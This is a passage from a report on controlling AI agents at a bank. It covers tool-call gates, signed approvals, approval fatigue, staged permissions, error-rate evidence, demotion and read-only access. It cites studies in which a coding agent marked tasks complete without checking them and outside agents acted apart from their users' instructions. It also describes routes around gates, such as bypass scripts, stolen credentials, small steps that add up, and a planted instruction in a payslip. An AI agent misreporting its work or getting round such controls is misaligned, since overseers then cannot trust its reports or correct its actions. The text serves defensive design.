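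Under these rules, the bank would let its agent run one approved program, "raise limit", on ordinary card accounts, without giving it write access to the table of credit limits. A general-purpose tool such as a browser doesn't fit the rules, because nobody can say in advance which data it will change.

Clark and Wilson's model for controlling changes in advance also requires each approved program to log enough for someone to reconstruct the operation later. A program that accepts unchecked input, such as a figure typed in by a customer, must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

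### A gated tool call, step by step

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), consultants Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu describe how a gate can handle a tool call. They report on an agent system that checked applicants' identities for a US consumer credit product. They don't name the lender, and its records are confidential, so the paper is more useful as a worked design than as evidence of results.

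In their design, software first wraps the call in an envelope. This holds a case identifier (one reference number carried by every step on the same customer's case), a hash of the data and a reference to the policy the agent relied on. For the increase from $3,000 to $8,000, the gate would then work as follows:

1. **Authorisation.** The gate checks that this agent may use the limit-setting tool, in this way, on this case.
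2. **Data boundary.** It checks that the data may go where the call would send it. A customer number and an amount can go to the bank's own card system, but a payslip can't go to an outside search service.
3. **Current policy.** It checks that the lending policy behind the request is valid, meaning an approved version that is in force today.
4. **Log the invocation.** It records that the call is about to run.
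5. **Execute.** The tool changes the limit.
6. **Log the result.** The gate records that the call finished, with hashes of what it sent and what came back.

If any of the first three checks fails, the gate logs the reason, the tool doesn't run and the case goes to a person.

The fourth step logs the invocation so that a record exists even if the gate fails before the sixth step logs the result. Suppose the gate logged only results, and its server crashed just after the card system had raised the limit. The customer would have $8,000 to spend, and the gate's log would have no record of the change. If the gate also logged the invocation, the log would show a call that started and never finished, and someone would know to investigate.

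That entry doesn't show whether the limit changed. The call may not have reached the card system, or it may have worked and the reply got lost. The bank has to check the card system before trying again. Repeating "set the limit to $8,000" does no harm, but repeating "raise the limit by $5,000" could raise the customer's limit to $13,000, and repeating a wire transfer could pay someone twice.

Guda and colleagues assume that the log entry is safely stored before the tool runs. They also number the events in each case in order, so a missing entry leaves a gap. Neither measure reveals a call that bypassed the gate, because the gate never numbered it and so its absence leaves no gap.

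### Tying an approval to one exact call

Some calls need a person's approval as well. If the approver simply clicks "yes" to "raise this customer's limit", the agent could use that approval for a different amount or a different customer. GOLDAi proposes that the system carrying out an action should reject any approval that has expired, or that someone issued for a different actor, account, amount or action. The submission doesn't prescribe a method. One way is to hash the exact call, which for the $8,000 increase could work like this:

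1. The gate writes the call in a fixed format: tool "set limit", customer A, current limit $3,000, new limit $8,000, policy version 14.
2. It hashes that text to get a fingerprint and shows the same text to the approver.
3. The approver logs in and approves at 10:01. An approval service outside the agent's control signs the fingerprint, the approver's name, an expiry time of 10:16 and a number that the gate will accept only once.
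4. When the agent makes the call, the gate hashes the tool name and details again. It lets the call through only if the fingerprint matches, the signature is valid, the time is before 10:16 and nobody has used the number before.

If the agent changes $8,000 to $80,000, or swaps in another customer, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate blocks the call. The gate also blocks the call if the agent tries to use the approval at 10:20, or to use it a second time at 10:05.

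The approval expires after 15 minutes because the facts behind it can change. The customer might miss a payment that afternoon. Facts can also change within the 15 minutes, so the fingerprint includes the current limit, and the card system should make the change only if that limit is still $3,000. If a fraud analyst cuts the limit to zero at 10:03, the agent's call fails instead of reopening the card.

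The approver has to see the details of the call itself, not the agent's description of it. An agent could describe an $80,000 limit as a routine increase, and the approver would sign a valid hash for the wrong amount. Because the hash only proves which call someone approved, it can't show whether they read it.

### Approving by habit

An approver who sees too many requests may stop reading them. If the agent proposes 300 increases a day and one analyst reviews them over seven and a half hours, the analyst has 90 seconds for each, with no breaks. That is enough time to read the amount, but probably not to check the customer's income against the payslip.

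The best evidence on this comes from people who use agents on their own files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, so the user couldn't make an informed choice. A few reports belong to both groups. In one case of the second kind, the agent asked to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it allowed any code hidden in the script to run.

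These figures don't measure how often a bank's staff would approve a bad change, because they come from cases where something had already gone wrong and because bank staff usually can't switch off the approval step. But staff could easily face uninformative prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, and that some give no context.

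One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The bank would sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether it could undo them. This reduces the number of prompts but depends on sorting the actions correctly, and Sufi's review of the ratings in *Can You Undo It?* showed that people disagree about how reversible many tools are.

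Another remedy is to let software review the requests, since software doesn't get tired. But it can misjudge the unclear cases that most need a second opinion. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

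A high approval rate is poor evidence that an agent should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what to permit, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. If 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, an analyst who approves every proposal without reading it will be right 98% of the time.

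Sprung accepts this and doesn't count a person who approves by reflex as an independent check. Sprung wants examiners to look at how much time reviewers had, whether they had enough context and how often they agreed with the model. A direct test would show better than any of these measures whether requests are approved because the agent is good or because the approver is inattentive. Over a month, the bank could plant 50 wrong increases among the real requests and block them from taking effect. If the analyst approves 30 of them, the approval step isn't working.

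### What the Aegis test measured

The most specific figures for a gate come from tests of Aegis, which can allow a tool call, block it or hold it for a person to review. Nian and colleagues report that it works with 14 agent frameworks and blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect. The attacks covered seven categories, including planted instructions and data theft. Aegis had six false positives in 500 harmless calls, a rate of 1.2%. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

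The delay figures are convincing because speed depends little on which attacks the researchers chose. But the figures exclude the time a held call waits for a person, which could be hours.

The perfect score is harder to interpret because the test set was curated, so it contains only attacks that somebody had already thought of. It can't show how the gate would do against someone who studies its rules and looks for a gap. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would only put the miss rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from their own tools and that the test is small.

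The test also evaluated calls individually, but some attacks become visible only across several calls. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes another gate, with 170 rules and detectors for seven kinds of multi-step attack. Its developers say current test suites, which evaluate each action separately, can't measure how much those detectors contribute.

The false positive rate of 1.2% per call may also mislead a bank. The harmless calls were database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing, and it's unclear from the summary how many of them changed anything. If the agent makes ten calls per case and the errors are independent, the gate will wrongly stop at least one call in about 11% of cases. And if one call in a thousand is harmful, reviewers will see about 12 false alarms for each real one, which is likely to encourage them to approve calls out of habit.

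According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a system called Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks on two public benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs finish. Its 4.9% block rate for harmless runs isn't necessarily worse than Aegis's 1.2% per call, since a run contains many calls.

None of these tests involved a bank, and all concerned attacks. They don't show how often a gate would stop an honest mistake, such as an agent misreading a customer's income.

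### Routes around the gate

A gate can only check the calls that reach it. In the design by Guda and colleagues, software checks at the end of each case whether the log shows that every rule was followed. They prove that this check is correct as long as every tool call and use of the model goes through the gate. If a script calls the card system directly, the log does not record the call, and the check may pass a case that broke the rules. Guda and colleagues call this the main way the guarantee fails in practice.

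Sprung calls complete coverage the design's hardest requirement, because covering 99% of routes isn't enough if money can be moved through the remaining 1%. A bank has to list every route, including databases, overnight batch jobs, suppliers' connections and staff workarounds. Examiners should then try to get past the gate, for example by using inherited credentials or triggering a retry.

The bank can also put rules in the system the agent is trying to change. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, does this for agents that manage Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes itself rejects forbidden requests from an agent's account, so the rules still apply if an agent steals a credential and skips the gateway. The design also gives the agent no direct network connection to the part of Kubernetes that accepts changes. Narasimha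 reports no measurements, but a bank could use the same approach by having its card system refuse any change from the agent's account that arrives without a valid signed approval.

That rule wouldn't stop an agent that had got hold of an employee's login, because the card system would see a member of staff.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

A gate applies the bank's rules, which can be out of date. Guda and colleagues describe a case from their own deployment in which the compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent could not use the new policy until it was signed off. The agent kept applying the old policy and put customers through checks they no longer needed. A gate that required an approved policy would have allowed this, because the old version was still the approved one. Internal audit found the problem, which operational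 monitoring had missed.

One proposed fix is to send cases to a person whenever a newer version of the policy has arrived but nobody has signed it off. This would work for known updates. It wouldn't help if the compliance team had written the policy wrongly, in which case a gate would apply the mistake to every customer.

False input can also produce a permitted action. Suppose a customer edits her payslip to double her income. The agent extracts the figure, the policy allows $8,000 at that income, and every check passes. Guda and colleagues concede that their design misses planted values like this if the outcome still complies with policy. To catch them, the bank can apply Clark and Wilson's rule about unchecked input by comparing the payslip with another source, such as the salary payments into her account, before the gate relies on it.

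An agent can also make a large change through a series of small permitted ones. If the gate allows increases of up to $500 without approval, an agent could raise one customer's limit by $500 a day for ten days, a total of $5,000. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

However, Sprung warns that denying every uncertain request can delay payments, block legitimate customers and overload the people who handle referrals. A bank will miss these problems if it counts only the bad actions its gate stopped, so it also needs to count the customers it wrongly refused.

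### Where the gate depends on the record

The gate needs a rule such as "no more than $1,000 in 90 days" to stop the ten $500 increases. It can apply that rule only if it has a record of earlier increases, including any that staff made or that bypassed the gate. That record has to come from the card system's own log, because the agent's account of its actions may be incomplete. The gate needs an independent record like this to enforce any rule about totals or sequences.

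An observer also needs the gate, whose approval record shows which of the changes in the card system's log the bank had permitted. The two controls cover different failures:

| Event | Gate | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests $80,000 against a $10,000 cap | Blocks it | Shows no change in the card system |
| A script uses the agent's account to bypass the gate | Doesn't see it | Shows a change with no matching approval |
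| The agent applies an outdated policy | Allows it | Helps auditors find every affected customer |
| The agent wires money to a wrong but permitted account | Allows it | Shows the error after the money has gone |

Neither control prevents the loss in the last row. For that payment, the bank needs either a better rule, such as one that checks the recipient's name against the account number, or an approver who reads the details.

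Guda and colleagues also require a complete record before a decision becomes final. Software rebuilds each case from its log before the system saves the outcome, and if anything is missing, the case goes to a person. This check runs after the agent has finished its tool calls, which posed little risk in their system because most of the tools they describe gathered information. At the invented bank, however, the agent sets the limit through a tool call, so the customer could have her $8,000 before the check found a missing entry. The bank should therefore run the check first and make the limit change the last step.

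## The case for widening permissions in stages

A bank that has installed a gate still has to decide which of the agent's calls can go through without human approval. Supporters of staged permissions think the bank should give the agent more freedom as evidence about its conduct builds up.

On this view, an agent's record on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. If a bank's agent has handled a thousand credit-limit increases well, the bank has learned little about how it would handle wire transfers, which use different tools, follow different policies and attract different fraudsters. The bank should therefore grant permissions for each task rather than for the agent as a whole, and withdraw them when the evidence stops applying, for instance because the model, the lending policy or the mix of customers has changed. Banks already treat staff this way. A new credit officer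 can approve small loans alone but must refer larger ones, and a manager can lower that limit after a run of bad decisions.

Staging also reduces the risk that analysts approve requests by habit. Once the agent has proved reliable on routine increases, the bank can let it make them alone, which gives the analyst time for the cases that need judgement.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that help keep online services running. It defines a system's authority as the strongest thing the system does without a new human decision. Under this definition, a system with a better model still has to perform well in tests at the level of authority the firm wants to grant before it gets that authority.

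### Five stages and what the observer supplies

The proposals use different names for their stages, but most follow roughly the same order. Applied to credit limits, it looks like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the observer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads customer files and past staff decisions | Every file it read, every refused attempt, anything it sent out |
| Shadow mode | Decides live cases, but nobody sees or uses its decisions | Its decision, the data and policy version behind it, the staff decision, and proof that nothing changed |
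| Propose | Recommends a limit, which staff enter themselves | The recommendation, what staff changed and how long they spent on it |
| Act with approval | Changes the limit after a person approves that exact call | A match between each change in the card system and an approval, plus results from planted errors |
| Act within limits | Makes increases up to a cap alone and refers the rest | Every change, running totals per customer, checks on a sample of cases, and an alarm that can cut its permissions |

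In shadow mode, the bank has to store the agent's decision before staff make theirs. Otherwise the agent may read the analyst's note in the customer's file and copy the answer, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

The agent makes its first write at the fourth stage, so the bank should run the readiness test for its observer before then. The earlier stages also need independent records, because the bank will use those records to justify promoting the agent. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) shows that an agent's own account of its progress can be misleading. The paper covers 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, and for 186 of them (58%) the paper's classifier found no check between the last edit and the mark. Separately, 40 of the 3,548 edits the agent requested never succeeded. These rates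 come from a single developer and product, so a bank's would differ.

### Five proposals compared

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) scores the controls around an agent. Evaluators give the agent outdated documents, missing approvals and unsafe tool calls, then rate it from 0 to 4 on 12 dimensions such as authority, tool safety and failure behaviour. In one illustrative case, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment under a policy that requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent passes if it holds the payment, then releases the same request once a finance approver agrees. *CAGE-1* sets no maximum error rate, so an agent with excellent controls could qualify while misreading one payslip in fifty.

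Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, promote an agent one skill at a time, based on how often people correct its work. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, specify a shared format for recording what people and agents do on the same task, and include an example rule for promoting agents based on those records. Narasimha sets separate permissions for development, staging and production systems, so an agent may restart a program freely in development but needs approval in production. Zhao and colleagues combine ideas from the systems they surveyed into a recommended path.

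| Proposal | Stages | Evidence for promotion | Who decides | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-1, by Sure | Experimental, assisted, supervised, controlled, assured | Scores on 12 dimensions, with software enforcing the high-risk ones | The firm, in a written deployment decision | None stated |
| Digital Apprentice, by Weber and Taneja | Observe only, sandbox, draft, autonomous | A low and falling correction rate, and a quality score where one exists | A person authorises each promotion | Automatic, if corrections or uncertainty pass a threshold |
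| CHAP, by Shahid and colleagues | Shadow, trial, production | A minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents or policy violations, and few overrides | People in roles that the operator names | An operator can lower the highest mode allowed |
| Kubernetes tiers, by Narasimha | Observe, propose, act, destructive actions | Accumulated evidence, with no test specified | The organisation; engineers approve risky production changes | A circuit breaker hands the case to a person after repeated failures or refusals |
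| Service operations, by Zhao and colleagues | Offline analysis, copilot, read-only investigator, supervised operator, bounded closed loop | Repeated shadow runs and small live trials | A review before each increase in authority | More unsupported actions or a change in monitoring coverage sends it back to shadow mode |

The proposals agree most on keeping people involved in decisions to widen an agent's permissions. They differ most on how much evidence is enough, and none gives a number of cases that a bank could adopt. Shahid and colleagues leave the thresholds to each operator because acceptable risk differs between fields. This is reasonable, but it leaves the bank with the hardest decision, which is how much evidence to require.

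A bank should copy two details of CHAP's rule. The rule calculates an agent's results separately for each version, so a new version doesn't inherit the old one's record. It also requires the agent to decline cases at about the expected rate. Suppose the agent refers 40 of every 100 requests to staff and gets the other 60 right. Its record has no errors, but it covers only the easier cases. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the number of eligible cases alongside the number attempted, which would show the 40 referrals.

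### The Digital Apprentice's promotion formula

Weber and Taneja give the most exact rule. They divide an agent's outputs on one skill into windows of *N* consecutive outputs. The correction rate, ρ, is the share of outputs in a window that needed a person's correction. The agent moves up a stage if

(C1 and C2) and (no scorer, or Q1) and *H* = 1

The terms mean the following:

- **C1:** ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
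- **C2:** ρ is at or below a fixed maximum.
- **Q1:** a large enough share of outputs reaches a minimum quality score. This applies only if the firm has a validated way to score them.
- ***H* = 1:** a person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

Suppose the bank uses windows of 200 cases and a maximum correction rate of 2%. Three windows ago, analysts corrected 12 of the agent's 200 proposed limits, or 6%. In the latest window they corrected 3, or 1.5%. The agent therefore meets C1 and C2. If the bank has no scorer, a manager can now authorise the promotion.

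Read literally, C1 would prevent the promotion of an agent that had needed no corrections from the start. If analysts corrected nothing three windows ago and nothing now, the correction rate hasn't fallen. A bank could fix this by requiring that the rate not rise.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also come from careless reviewers, and they too recommend planting errors. The problem gets worse after promotion to the autonomous stage, where people step in only for exceptions. They correct fewer outputs because they see fewer, so the correction rate could fall in the week after promotion even if the agent's work got worse. Automatic checks for drift continue to run, but the bank also needs people to review a random sample, and should calculate the correction rate from that sample alone.

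The formula treats all corrections alike, but CHAP lets a reviewer record whether a correction kept the agent's intention or replaced it. An analyst who rewrites a clumsy message to the customer has found a different problem from one who cuts the proposed limit from $8,000 to $5,000. When deciding whether to let the agent change limits, the bank should count the second kind of correction.

### What has been tested

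None of these proposals includes evidence that agents promoted under its rules later did well in live work. CAGE-1's cases are illustrations, and Narasimha reports no measurements. CHAP is a draft with two working implementations, which pass the same technical tests. Those tests can show that the software handles messages correctly, but not that its promotion rule picks safe agents.

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each part. One language model wrote answers based on a professional's methods, and another scored them. Giving the first model structured material about those methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the topics changed, the score fell to 0.930, and switching to a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. The pilot shows how the software might measure quality and respond to a drop. The pilot didn't test promotion from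 one stage to the next, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals.

Zhao and colleagues provide the best picture of what researchers have tried. They audited 22 systems that use language models to run online services and classed each by what it did in its evaluation. Fourteen only gave advice, and six investigated problems with read-only access. None made changes with a person's approval. Two, Nissist and STRATUS, could make changes on their own within set limits. Nissist had a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS had results from interactive benchmarks. Neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

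The audit found no examples at the approval stage, which many banks would regard as the safe compromise. A bank therefore can't cite it as proof that an agent with an approver is ready for customers' accounts. The audit covers IT operations rather than banking, and the lack of examples doesn't show that approval works badly.

The strongest result in the survey comes from Narya, a system that predates language-model agents. It predicts failures in virtual machines and takes preventive steps from a fixed list. Its developers could measure outcomes in production over 15 months because the system had few possible actions and its results were easy to measure. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. At the invented bank, small limit increases fit that description better than wire transfers.

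### How many clean cases are enough

The 3/*n* limit from the observer's readiness test also applies to the agent's own decisions. Suppose the agent has decided *n* cases without an error. If its true error rate were *p* and the cases were independent, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bank can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make this chance less than 5%. To find the boundary:

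1. Set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

In three days, at 100 cases a day, the bank can collect the 300 clean cases that bound the error rate near 1%. But an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost one customer a day with the wrong limit. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 clean cases, which would take 300 days to collect.

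One error in 300 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the bank then needs about 470 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%. In the earlier example of the promotion formula, 3 corrections in 200 cases met the 2% maximum, but the true rate could be nearly 4%.

How low the bound should be depends on what an error costs. Suppose it costs the bank $5 to have an analyst review a case, and that the analyst catches every error. Review stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below $5 divided by the average loss from an error. With invented losses, the bank would need this much evidence:

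| Action | Average loss per error | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 limit increase | $50 | 10% | About 30 | Less than a day |
| $50,000 limit increase | $5,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | 30 days |
| $50,000 wire transfer with no recovery | $50,000 | 0.01% | About 30,000 | 300 days |

The calculation shows why one promotion rule can't suit every task. Its result is a minimum rather than a target, because it leaves out the harm to a customer who takes on debt she can't afford and the bank's duty to follow its own lending rules even when the loss is small.

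The cases also have to resemble those the agent will handle later. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, a run of 300 cases includes about six of them. Six cases without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 39% for that group. The bank could wait for more self-employed applicants, or let the agent act alone only for customers with a regular salary. The same problem applies to amounts, because a $50,000 request may involve different documents from a $500 one and attract more capable fraudsters. Zhao and colleagues expect greater authority to come as many narrow permissions rather than one broad one, and these figures support that view.

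It is harder to ensure that the test cases are independent of one another. If the agent has misinterpreted the policy's rule on bonuses, it will get every case with a bonus wrong. The bank may learn little more from three hundred cases that depend on the same rule than from one. A test set should therefore include cases chosen to cover each rule and each kind of customer, as well as a random sample.

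The number of apparently clean cases also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a test with planted errors shows that the reviewer catches only 40% of them, 300 apparently clean cases put the upper bound on the error rate at 3 ÷ (300 × 0.4), or 2.5%, instead of 1%.

A bank can also mislead itself by repeating a test until the agent passes. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without a mistake. If the bank allows ten runs, restarting the count after each failure, that agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The bank should set the number of attempts in advance and allow a new one only after engineers have found and fixed the cause of the last failure.

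### What shadow mode cannot test

Shadow mode lets the bank collect many cases without risking a customer's money, but the agent never sees the results of its own writes. Suppose a customer asks for an $8,000 credit limit, the agent would approve it, and an analyst grants $5,000. When she applies again, her file shows the analyst's $5,000 limit, whereas in live use it would show the agent's $8,000 limit. If the agent treats a high existing limit as a sign that she is a good risk, one generous decision could lead to another. The bank wouldn't see this in shadow mode, because the analyst's decision goes into the file each time.

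Some technical faults, such as a timeout halfway through a change, also appear only when the agent writes. Staff can create these faults in a test copy of the card system, but only the ones they think of.

Customers change their behaviour too. While analysts make the decisions, nobody outside the bank has a reason to study the agent. Once the agent decides alone, applicants may discover which wording or documents it accepts and tell others. Results from a thousand shadow cases before that point would then overstate how well the agent performs afterwards.

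Shadow mode also measures agreement with staff, who can be wrong. If analysts wrongly refuse people with irregular incomes, an agent that copies them gets a perfect score. When staff refuse someone the agent would have approved, the bank never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Shahid and colleagues caution that human reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed, so a bank shouldn't treat every override as the correct answer. A second analyst could decide the cases where the agent and the first analyst disagree, without being told who gave which answer.

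An agent can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, a test in which agents look for the cause of a failure in an online service. The agents named the correct service in 76% of cases but gave a valid causal path in only 61.5%. A credit agent could approve the right limit because it misread two figures in ways that cancelled out, so the bank would need to check the income figure and policy clause the agent used as well as its final decision.

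No single kind of test fills all these gaps. A small live trial is the only stage that combines write access with real customers, because a test copy has no real customers and shadow mode doesn't let the agent write. A bank therefore can't skip the live trial, however good the shadow results are. The bank might let the agent raise limits by up to $500 for 1% of customers, and have staff check every case the same day.

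A new model version weakens the evidence the bank has collected. If the provider replaces the model every six months, the bank gets about 18,000 cases on each version, which is enough for a bound of 1 in 6,000 at best and never 1 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues point out that the tools an agent calls can also change, even when the model's name stays the same.

When a bank updates an agent, it can shorten the next shadow period by first replaying old cases. If it has kept the customer's file, the policy and the tool results exactly as they were, it can run the new version on thousands of past requests before releasing it. Zhao and colleagues recommend replaying failures in particular after an update. Khan and Kumar K S would cut an agent's permissions automatically if its replay results got worse, for example after a model upgrade. The bank still needs a shadow period, because the new version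 may ask for a document that the old one never requested, and the stored case won't contain it.

### Taking permissions away

In Weber and Taneja's scheme, a person must authorise each promotion to a higher stage, but the system demotes the agent automatically if its correction rate or its uncertainty about unfamiliar cases gets too high. To return, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation. This is sensible for a bank, because giving more customers wrong limits while a faulty agent awaits demotion is worse than using staff time on a mistaken demotion.

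The bank could demote the agent by changing the gate's settings so that increases the gate used to allow would wait for an analyst. The agent wouldn't need to cooperate or even be told.

The bank needs to set the threshold for demotion carefully. Suppose staff check all 100 of the day's cases, and the agent's normal error rate is 0.5%. If two errors in a day trigger demotion, chance alone will demote the agent about every 11 days. If the bank sets the trigger at four, that will happen about once in 600 days. But the higher trigger also responds more slowly to a real problem. If the error rate rises to 3%, it takes about three days on average to demote the agent, by which time around nine customers have the wrong limit. Weber and Taneja base their trigger on a rate so that ordinary variation doesn't keep moving an agent up and down, but they don't specify the rate.

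Sampling slows the response further. If staff check only 5 of the 100 cases each day, they will take about a week on average to find the first error at that 3% rate. Around 20 customers will have wrong limits by then. The bank can shorten the delay by having software check every change against its policy and staff look for the errors that software can't detect.

A correction rate can rise because the agent has got worse. Weber and Taneja note that it can also rise because the professional's methods or the scoring criteria have changed. When a bank adopts a stricter lending policy, for example, analysts will correct an agent that still follows the old one. The immediate response should be the same whatever the cause, because customers are getting the wrong limit. The repair depends on the cause, and engineers will waste their time if they retrain a model when somebody forgot to update a policy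 file.

Some changes should return the agent to shadow mode before any errors appear. Zhao and colleagues would do this if the monitoring data no longer cover the same activity. For example, if the card system stops logging one kind of limit change after an upgrade, the error count may fall because the bank can't see the errors. The bank should treat the lower count as lost evidence rather than an improvement.

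Demoting the agent stops further harm but leaves its earlier changes in place. The bank then has to use its independent record to find every limit the agent has set since its work was last known to be good, and review each one.

Demoting an agent also requires people who can take over its work. If staff spend ten minutes on a request, 100 requests take about 17 hours, which is more than two analysts can do in a day. After a year of letting the agent do the work, the bank may have moved those analysts elsewhere, and the ones who remain may be out of practice. Managers will then hesitate to demote an agent that has started making mistakes. To keep demotion a realistic option, the bank has to keep some staff working on these cases and rehearse the handover, even though this reduces the savings from using an agent.

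### The case for stopping at read-only

Because a bank would need so much evidence before letting an agent make wire transfers, it might decide to keep the agent's access read-only. The agent could still collect a customer's records, compare them with the policy and explain what it found, while staff made every change. The bank would get much of the benefit without needing to prove that the agent's error rate was below 1 in 10,000.

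Events in October 2026 seem to support this. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, which draws on reports by Axios, Reuters and CNBC, describes restrictions at several financial firms. They concern outside agents that customers use to get into their own accounts, not agents that the banks run themselves. The measures also differ:

- **Citi** doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions directly on its digital platforms. It allows limited read-only access through certain approved open-banking providers, which pass account data to other companies with the customer's permission.
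- **Morgan Stanley** has blocked outside agents from its platforms. A source familiar with the firm said it hadn't seen rogue agents in its systems.
- **JPMorgan** is restricting outside agents. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting just any agent in was too risky for customers and the bank.
- **Bank of America** is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who would be liable for a payment that an agent authorises. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to make sure a person authorises money leaving an account.
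- **Charles Schwab** is blocking unauthorised agents to keep control of authentication and its customers' experience. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the number was not high.

Axios also reported that many banks had approved read-only access or were moving towards it. Some outside agents had contacted bank call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, but the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. The restrictions are therefore evidence of what banks fear, but only weak evidence of how often agents cause harm.

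They are also weak evidence about banks' own agents. Some customers had reportedly given outside agents their usernames and passwords, which may leave a bank unable to tell whether the customer or the software is acting. The bank hasn't chosen the model, can't see the agent's instructions and won't find out when the provider changes them, so it can't collect the evidence that any stage of the ladder requires. The invented bank can do all of this for its own agent, which uses a dedicated service account and works through the bank's gate. A bank can therefore refuse write access to outside agents and still grant it to its own in stages. Moynihan's position is closer to acting with approval than to read-only, since an agent could prepare a payment and a person authorise it.

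An agent that can only read can still do harm. Narasimha draws on a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison and Meta that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: text from an untrusted source, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something. An agent that reads customers' uploads and account records has the first two. If it can also search the web, a hidden instruction in a payslip could make it put an account number in a search query, so a read-only agent also needs the gate's check on where data may go. Even with that check, whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider, unless the bank runs the model itself.

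Agents can also spread secrets by repeating them. In the 45 coding sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 1,326 records contained text that looked like a password or other credential. Only 44 of those records were prompts people had typed, and the rest were the agent's messages and the inputs it sent to tools.

A more ordinary danger is that staff act on what a read-only agent tells them. Sure gives the example of an agent that summarises risks and options for executives, which can influence major decisions without carrying out any transactions. At the bank, an agent might report an income of $90,000 when the payslip shows $60,000. If the analyst trusts the summary and enters an $8,000 limit, the customer gets the same wrong limit as if the agent had set it. The card system's log would show only the analyst's login. To find the cause, investigators would need a record of what the agent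 read and what it told the analyst, so a read-only agent needs an observer too.

Keeping agents read-only also limits how much work they can take over. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, argue that much office work lies between computer systems, where employees copy data, prepare replies and start approvals. A read-only agent can find the information, but somebody still has to do the rest. They recommend that smaller companies aim for agents that prepare decisions or act with approval, and let agents handle standard cases without approval only after results are stable. They consider autonomous high-value payments an unsuitable starting point. The paper is conceptual and includes no field test, so it doesn't measure how much a bank would lose by keeping agents read-only.

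The invented bank could estimate that loss from its own work. If an analyst spends eight minutes reading a file and two minutes entering the change, a good read-only agent could save up to eight minutes, though less if the analyst checks its summary properly. Write access would save at most the other two minutes. At 100 requests a day, that is a little over three hours. For limit increases, the bank might reasonably decide that write access isn't worth the trouble.

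Other writes are worth more because delay can lose money. If a customer reports a stolen card at three in the morning, an agent that can freeze it immediately may prevent a loss that a read-only agent could only report. A mistaken freeze may leave someone unable to pay for a taxi, but staff can lift it in the morning. A blanket read-only rule would forbid the freeze along with wire transfers, which staff may never get back.

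## What regulators require a bank to record and control

A US bank doesn't have to show a supervisor that an observer is monitoring its AI agent before letting the agent freeze stolen cards overnight. The federal banking agencies have no rule requiring this, and would judge the bank's decision under broader rules on internal controls, probably after something had gone wrong.

Binding rules require US brokers to have automatic controls on the orders they send to stock markets, and from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require logging in systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A firm can be penalized just for breaking rules like these. Most of what regulators have written specifically about agents is supervisory guidance or proposals. Guidance describes good practice for banks or examiners, and a proposal has no force until a regulator adopts it.

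### US model-risk guidance leaves agents out

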